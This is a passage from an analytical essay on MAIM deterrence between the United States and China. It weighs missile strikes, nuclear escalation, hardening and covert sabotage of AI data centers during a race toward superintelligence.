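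Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply to particular methods. A country that avoided recursion could keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would lose much less by holding back than by being attacked. They expect MAIM to be temporary and hope it can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can verify each other's restraint.

The delay is then useful mainly if governments negotiate during it. A missile strike would make those talks much harder and give the victim a strong reason to hide its next data center. Quiet sabotage would damage relations less, but it would probably cause a shorter delay.

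### What does unequal exposure change?

MAIM assumes that each side can disrupt the other, which is roughly true of hacking and spying but not of conventional missiles. Mueller argues that a country's vulnerability reassures its rivals only if they believe they could hurt it badly enough to influence its behavior. By that standard, exposed American campuses do little to reassure China. He also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough on purpose, since its AI industry is large and privately owned, with a lot of redundancy.

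The imbalance also works against MAIM. China has more reason to sabotage its rival because it is behind in compute, but it is less able to attack openly than the United States. The United States has less need to attack because it can slow China by restricting chip exports. The threat of physical attack therefore restrains China more than it restrains the United States, which is more likely to reach superintelligence first.

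The country that is ahead could still be tempted to strike. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars that states start to secure the advantages of advanced AI, as well as wars to deny them to a rival. The country that is behind may decide not to strike at all. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies develop advanced AI first, then copy their work and apply it better. Attacking those companies would spoil that plan.

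If China did fear an American strike, it would have good reasons to hide its compute, harden it, or rush to finish a project before the strike came. Hardening poses a particular problem under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation gives others ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But China might harden its data centers simply because American missiles can reach them, and American officials could then mistake a defensive measure for a bid for dominance.

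MAIM's critics would rather make AI projects hard to disable. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts avoiding disaster, mainly through resilience, ahead of winning the race. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States hardens its projects, keeps them secret and threatens massive retaliation. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

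Resilience seems the better choice for sites that are already exposed, because it reduces what an attacker can gain and threatens no one. Secrecy is more doubtful, since it makes misjudgments more likely. Mueller points out that a country can't maximize both its own protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

### A crisis while the American advantage lasts

Suppose that American companies seem close to a recursion during a standoff over Taiwan. Both governments believe that American forces in the western Pacific can destroy much of China's AI compute, and that China can't do the same in return.

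China's most tempting military targets would be the American launchers and bases, not data centers in Texas. The launchers and bases are within range, and destroying them would protect Chinese data centers and everything else the Americans could use them to hit. American commanders would know this and might want to fire their missiles before losing them, so each side could attack mainly because it expected the other to attack.

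This fear has a simple logic. Let *A* be what a country saves by striking first if its rival really is about to attack, and *C* the cost of starting a war that would otherwise not have happened. Striking first makes sense if:

chance that the rival is about to attack > C ÷ (C + A)

A government should be at least 91% sure before it strikes if *A* is a tenth of *C*, but 50% is enough if the two are equal. Concentrated bases and unprotected aircraft make *A* large for both sides, which makes a crisis more dangerous even if neither government wants a war.

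*The Conventional Balance of Terror* (Lim and Fearon, 2025) recommends that the United States rely on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, which are harder to destroy in a surprise attack. This would give both sides less incentive to strike first. It would also make the threat to Chinese data centers harder for China to eliminate, so China would have less reason to attack at once but just as much reason to harden the data centers.

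An American campaign against China's inland data centers could also escalate before it hit any of them. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* warns that if the United States attacked the command networks of China's conventional missiles, Beijing could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The campaign might well include those networks, because China would use the missiles against American ships and bases.

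### A crisis after long-range missiles have removed it

Now suppose China has enough accurate conventional missiles to hit American campuses from its own territory, and the United States has similar weapons. This crisis is closer to what MAIM describes. Bases in Japan matter less, so China has less reason to attack them at the start.

Data centers don't launch missiles, so destroying the other side's doesn't protect your own. If both countries' launchers are mobile or well hidden, *A* is small and neither gains much by striking first. The data centers become hostages, much as cities did in the Cold War, and a government that values its own has a reason not to attack the other side's.

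But the country that is behind may not value the two sides' data centers equally. The United States hosts roughly eight times as much AI compute as China. If each lost half, the ratio would stay the same, but American companies would lose eight times as much, and China might escape an imminent defeat. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. Threatening to hit Chinese data centers in return might therefore not deter China. The United States would then have to threaten something more valuable, which would make escalation more likely.

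Every launch would also risk the other side mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) describes how road-mobile missiles and submarines have made China's nuclear forces more likely to survive a first strike, so its leaders, like American ones, could wait for a missile to land before responding.

Long-range missiles would probably make a deliberate first strike on bases less likely but make a catastrophic mistake more likely once shooting began. It is hard to say whether a crisis would be safer overall with or without them. Without them, a crisis could at least begin and end in the western Pacific, while a crisis with them would put both homelands under attack from the start.

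### Is it distance or nuclear weapons that protects data centers?

Nuclear weapons probably protect both countries' data centers more than distance does. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He says a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker.

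China's inland hubs are the best test of whether fear of escalation deters strikes, because American weapons can already reach them. In the war games about Taiwan, American teams avoided China's economic infrastructure because they feared escalation, not because it was too far away. Distance and fear of escalation both protect American campuses, so it is harder to tell how much each contributes. If China's conventional missiles can eventually reach Texas, fear of nuclear war will be the main protection left.

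The auction also explains why Russia's nuclear weapons didn't protect Yandex. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, and it was hard to believe that Russia would start a nuclear war over a few data centers. An American threat to start one over a single campus would be hard to believe too. A threat to retaliate if several dozen campuses were destroyed would be much more credible, so nuclear weapons protect a country's compute as a whole better than they protect any single site.

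Fearon thinks superintelligence is very unlikely to make nuclear deterrence obsolete, though MAIM's supporters could object that it might. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, in thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by another route. If he is right, the threat of nuclear retaliation would still protect data centers, and rivals would have less reason to attack them because the winner of the AI race couldn't safely conquer a nuclear power. But a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still strike a rival's data centers.

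### Can covert attacks escape the nuclear threat?

Covert attacks are the main gap in this protection. Mueller is confident that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, though nobody knows in advance where that limit is. No country could bomb American data centers anonymously, but hackers or a bribed employee might never be traced. These attacks can be so cheap that a country will try them even if they will probably fail. Distance doesn't prevent them, since hackers can reach a data center in Memphis as easily as one in Hohhot.

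Staying hidden limits what such attacks can achieve. Mueller notes that an attack small enough to deny may also do little damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can work even if attackers can't be identified, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the attacker is. But the company has to know it has been sabotaged. If a spoiled training run looks like an ordinary failure, the company loses time without learning that anyone objected to its work. To send a warning, the attacker has to make the sabotage obvious, and the victim may then work out who did it.

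Better methods of tracing attacks would help both countries. They would make secret sabotage riskier and, unlike more missiles or hidden data centers, would give neither side a new reason to strike first.
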